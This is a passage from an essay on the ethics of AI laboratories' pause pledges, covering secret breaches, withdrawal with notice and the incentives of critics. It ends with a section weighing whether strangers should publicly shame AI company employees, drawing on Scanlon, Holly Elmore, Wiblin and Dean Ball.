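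Declining a pledge openly can be much better for the other participants than signing it falsely. Suppose a pledge takes effect once eight of ten laboratories have signed, and slows the frontier only if eight of them stop. Seven sign sincerely, but the eighth signs for the publicity and keeps training in secret. If stopping costs each laboratory $500 million, the seven lose $3.5 billion without slowing the frontier. If the eighth had declined, the pledge would never have taken effect, and the seven would have spent only the effort of signing.

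Philosophers have several explanations of why breaking a promise is wrong, and most of them apply here. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), bases his on assurance. If I deliberately lead you to expect that I will do something, knowing that you want to be sure of it, I must do it unless you release me or I have a special justification. An abstention pledge exists almost entirely to give that assurance. In the assurance game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a developer that abstains because it trusts a false promise gets 0 instead of the 2 it could have had by training.

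A small developer can join for show without lying. Signing a pledge whose limit it could never reach does little harm as long as it says that it could never reach it. But if it lets the organisers count it as a laboratory that has given up frontier training, it helps to mislead everyone trying to estimate whether enough have joined.

Breaking the pledge is less serious if a member gives three months' notice, explains its reasons and doesn't start training until the notice period ends, because the others then have time to adjust. Anthropic publicly withdrew its promise to pause, which was closer to this than to a secret breach. A member may also be free to resume training at once if the others have already broken the pledge, since it promised restraint as part of a joint effort that no longer exists.

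Critics can discourage pledges by attacking only the laboratories that make them. If a laboratory that promises to stop large training runs for six months resumes after four and gets a month of hostile headlines, while a rival that never stopped gets none, the next laboratory will learn not to promise anything. The first laboratory broke its word and should answer for that, but it did pause for four months, and reporters should also ask its rival why it never paused.

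### Shaming employees in public

Even if an employee is to blame, it doesn't follow that strangers should shame them. Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks they sometimes should. She says in an interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that she called Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" for joining Anthropic, and that nobody who works there can be serious about safety. She suspects that some people with equity in Anthropic or OpenAI hope their company wins. She thinks they want to reach the next era safely but don't much care who controls it, which she compares to a coup against everyone on Earth.

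There is a practical case for her approach. Laboratories depend on a few skilled people, and Brookings calls the risk of losing them potentially fatal. A company can ignore a petition more easily than it can ignore recruits who are embarrassed to accept its offers. Wiblin thinks public criticism has achieved a lot with modest effort, partly because companies fear their staff will decide they are the bad guys. Social disapproval can also affect people before any law does. Some researchers who would never read a philosophy paper may listen to an old friend who is angry with them.

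However, Wiblin's argument supports something narrower. He wants staff to object loudly and sometimes quit, and journalists and experts to expose what companies do wrong. None of that requires strangers to denounce an engineer by name. The protesters outside Anthropic's office in March were likewise rallying against the race between companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts their number at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

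One danger of naming individuals is violence. The policy writer Dean Ball said that whenever he had written about existential risk in recent months, people had called him a mass murderer. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* quotes Ball arguing that such rhetoric could always have caused violence, and that this now seemed "no longer hypothetical". He blamed a fringe of the AI safety world. Most critics of AI companies don't talk this way, but a speaker with a large audience can't choose who hears the message.

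Strangers also know too little to judge. They rarely know whether an employee has argued against a run, reported a fault or refused a transfer, and confidentiality rules may prevent the employee from saying so. According to Zvi's account of interviews by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, companies discourage current staff from discussing existential risk, mainly through cultural pressure. Outside hostility could make those staff less willing to talk, and could drive out the people with scruples first, leaving the work to somebody like George's keen replacement.

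Punishment is hard to control when many people take part. One rude message does little harm, but ten thousand can make someone's life miserable, and each sender can say that theirs made no difference. A critic who blames employees for their tiny contributions to a dangerous model can't use that excuse. Courts at least limit punishment. According to Noahpinion, Senator Bernie Sanders is drafting a bill that would ban superintelligence and allow 20-year prison sentences for people who work on it. The sentence is severe, but an accused researcher would have had notice of the law and would get a trial, while someone targeted by an online crowd gets neither.

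Criticism by name is easier to defend when its target has power over the decision and has spoken about it publicly. Amodei can respond to an article about why Anthropic declined a particular pledge, and he can change the decision. A 25-year-old engineer who joined six months ago can do neither. A friend who thinks the engineer should leave can say so privately, and is more likely than a public critic to know what the engineer would give up by leaving.
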